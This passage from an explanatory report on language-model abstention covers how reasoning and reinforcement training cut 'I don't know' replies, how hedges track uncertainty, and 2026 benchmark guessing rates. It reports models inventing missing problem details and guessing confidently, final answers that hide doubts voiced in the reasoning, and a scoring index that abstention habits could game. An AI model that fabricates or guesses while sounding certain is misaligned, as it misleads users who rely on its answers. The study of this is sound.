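The trained model declined more unanswerable questions than the model it started from, and became competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on those questions. But the same scores discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. If the model can tell that a question is answerable and has a 10% chance of getting it right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" loses 1 point.

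Liang and colleagues wanted the model to recognise defective questions, and the penalty stops it from declining mathematics problems it could solve. However, the same method applied to trivia would produce a model that does well on much of AbstentionBench but guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a sound question.

### The effect of reasoning training

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the other, s1.1, came from Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate. When a problem lacked necessary information, the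 reasoning models often invented it and then solved the problem.

Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which stayed level on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. More reasoning had a mixed effect on OpenAI's o1.

The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models saved after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved as the model learned to imitate example replies and then to produce replies like those preferred in comparisons. It got worse in the final stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and following precise instructions. On questions with missing details, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the imitation stage.

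Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading predicts this. Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect that the reward is responsible, but they didn't test this by changing the reward. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain when they should, without many more inappropriate abstentions. The models could therefore recognise more of the defects than their default replies suggested.

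### Whether hedges match a model's uncertainty

Models can also hedge out of habit. Zhou and colleagues found that nine chat models were right less often when they hedged than when they were emphatic, so the wording gave some indication of correctness. A stricter test is to compare a model's wording with its own uncertainty. A model that answers a question with "Texas" half the time and "Wyoming" the other half should hedge every reply, but it doesn't need to hedge if it always answers "Idaho".

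Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a measure of this kind in 2024. It penalizes a model for answering firmly when its other replies contradict the answer, and for hedging on an answer it gives consistently. They found that the wording of models at the time poorly reflected their uncertainty.

Reasoning models often express doubt before they reach an answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues judged this reasoning along with the final answers, they found more expressions of uncertainty. The final answers remained definite, however, so a reader who saw only those would not learn of the doubt.

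A model that expresses doubt in its reasoning may still have the answer. Counting such doubts as abstentions also increased the share of abstentions that were inappropriate, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Such a model also expresses doubt about questions it can answer, so part of its hedging is a habit from training.

Pan and colleagues show that a model's confidence can look better or worse depending on who measures it. They estimated the confidence of Qwen3 32B on one set of factual questions in three ways:

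| Source of the confidence estimate | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| A separate model that reads Qwen's reasoning | 0.039 |
| A probe on Qwen's internal activity | 0.098 |
| How often Qwen chooses to answer when asked repeatedly | 0.122 |

All three estimates separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs above 0.91. Only the last one comes from Qwen's own decisions to answer or abstain, and only it showed overconfidence on the questions Qwen was most inclined to answer. A well-calibrated probe therefore doesn't prove that the model's own replies are well calibrated.

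### Guessing rates of current models

The models in these studies are now at least a year old. The most extensive public figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers business, health, law, science, the humanities and software engineering. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and all of them have an answer, like the rodeo question.

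The company publishes accuracy, the guessing rate (which it calls the hallucination rate) and a net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. It groups partial answers with abstentions when it computes the guessing rate.

The rates for autumn 2026 vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives much lower rates for Google's models, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

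| Model | Guessing rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | at most 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | at most about 77% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | at most about 68% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most about 66% |

Claude Fable 5.2's guessing rate follows from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, which imply 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and 9 abstentions or partial answers. The upper limits for the other models come from the ranking. The three best results for accuracy, the lowest of them 77%, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings, with GPT-6.2 Astra the next most accurate model. Fable 5.2 also has the three best net scores, so no other model scores above 64. Since

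accuracy = (net score + guessing rate) / (1 + guessing rate),

with the net score written as a fraction, a model with a guessing rate of 11% can't have an accuracy above about 68%.

Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it still has the best net score because there are so few such questions. A user who cares only about the number of errors might prefer a model that knows less but guesses less often.

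### Whether a low guessing rate reflects knowledge

Random abstention can produce a guessing rate of 4%, as it did with Model B, so Argon's rate alone doesn't rule it out, but Argon's accuracy makes it unlikely. If Argon answered only 30% of the questions correctly, a guessing rate of 4% would mean about 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, and it would be right on 91% of the questions it attempted. If it had chosen those questions at random, it could have answered about 91% of the whole test correctly. Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, couldn't have exceeded 88% even if it could have correctly answered every question it didn't attempt or answered only partly. The higher Argon's actual accuracy, the stronger this argument becomes.

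Unless Argon's accuracy is very low, it must therefore abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong. The published rates don't show how many correct answers it withholds. If its accuracy were 50%, it would abstain on about 48 questions per 100, and the rates would be the same whether it would have got 5 of those right or 15. Only a second run in which it had to answer every question would show the actual number.

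The guessing rate means little without accuracy. On an earlier version of the test, reported in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%. With about a billion parameters, the model is probably too small to have learned many of the facts.

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index can also reward a habit of abstaining. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and the share of missed questions on which the model abstained counts for 5%. Of these 15 points, model A would get 9.2 and model C would get 5. Model B would get 6.8, more than the 6 it would get by answering everything, even though it abstains at random and this lowers its net score from 20 to 14. A developer who trained towards this part of the index could gain by making a model abstain more often, even if the model learned nothing about when to abstain.

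### Changes between versions and settings

Comparing a model with its predecessor gives some idea of whether the newer model abstains on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

Suppose accuracy rose from 56% to 60%. The older model would then have answered about 96 of every 100 questions and been right on 58% of those, while the newer one would have answered about 80 and been right on 75%. Most of the new abstentions probably replaced wrong answers. If both models had abstained at random, the newer one would have had to be able to answer another 17% of the test correctly, which is possible but less likely. Results for OpenAI's earlier models on SimpleQA were similar.

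GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, at 51%, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy between the two tests. The change had little effect on another possible source of error, which is that models could have seen the test's public questions in training. Over 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

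Changing a model's reasoning effort can affect its guessing rate as much as moving to a new version. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% of the questions it missed at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they let s1.1 reason at greater length, though Carbon may also have answered more questions correctly. Reports that give a single guessing rate for a model should therefore state the reasoning effort used.

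### What these measurements can't show about cause

Tests of finished models measure how the models behave but don't identify the cause. A low guessing rate could result from abstention labels based on the model's own answers, from an error penalty in reinforcement learning, or from raters who liked cautious replies. It could also come from an instruction the developer places before every question, since Pan and colleagues changed how often models declined to answer just by rewording the prompt.

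The tested system may include more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists several Claude models with a "fallback", and one entry names an older model, Opus 4.8, as the fallback. If the fallback supplies some of the replies, the guessing rate partly reflects the fallback's training.

Neither high nor poor discrimination proves what raters taught a model. A model can learn about its own gaps from its original training text, as the work of Kadavath and colleagues suggests, and later training may only encourage it to use that information. If a model discriminates poorly, it may never have had a usable signal, or a later stage that rewarded only correct answers may have undone what the raters taught.

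The saved versions of Tülu 3 come closer to identifying a cause, because they show what changed at each stage. But each stage also brought new prompts, new replies and a different training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the people or models that judged the replies. Kang and colleagues used a cleaner design, keeping the number of abstentions in the training data fixed and changing only which questions they belonged to. A developer could test raters in the same way by training two copies of a model on the same comparisons, with raters seeing the model's success rate on each question for only one copy. The developer would then force both copies to answer the questions they decline.
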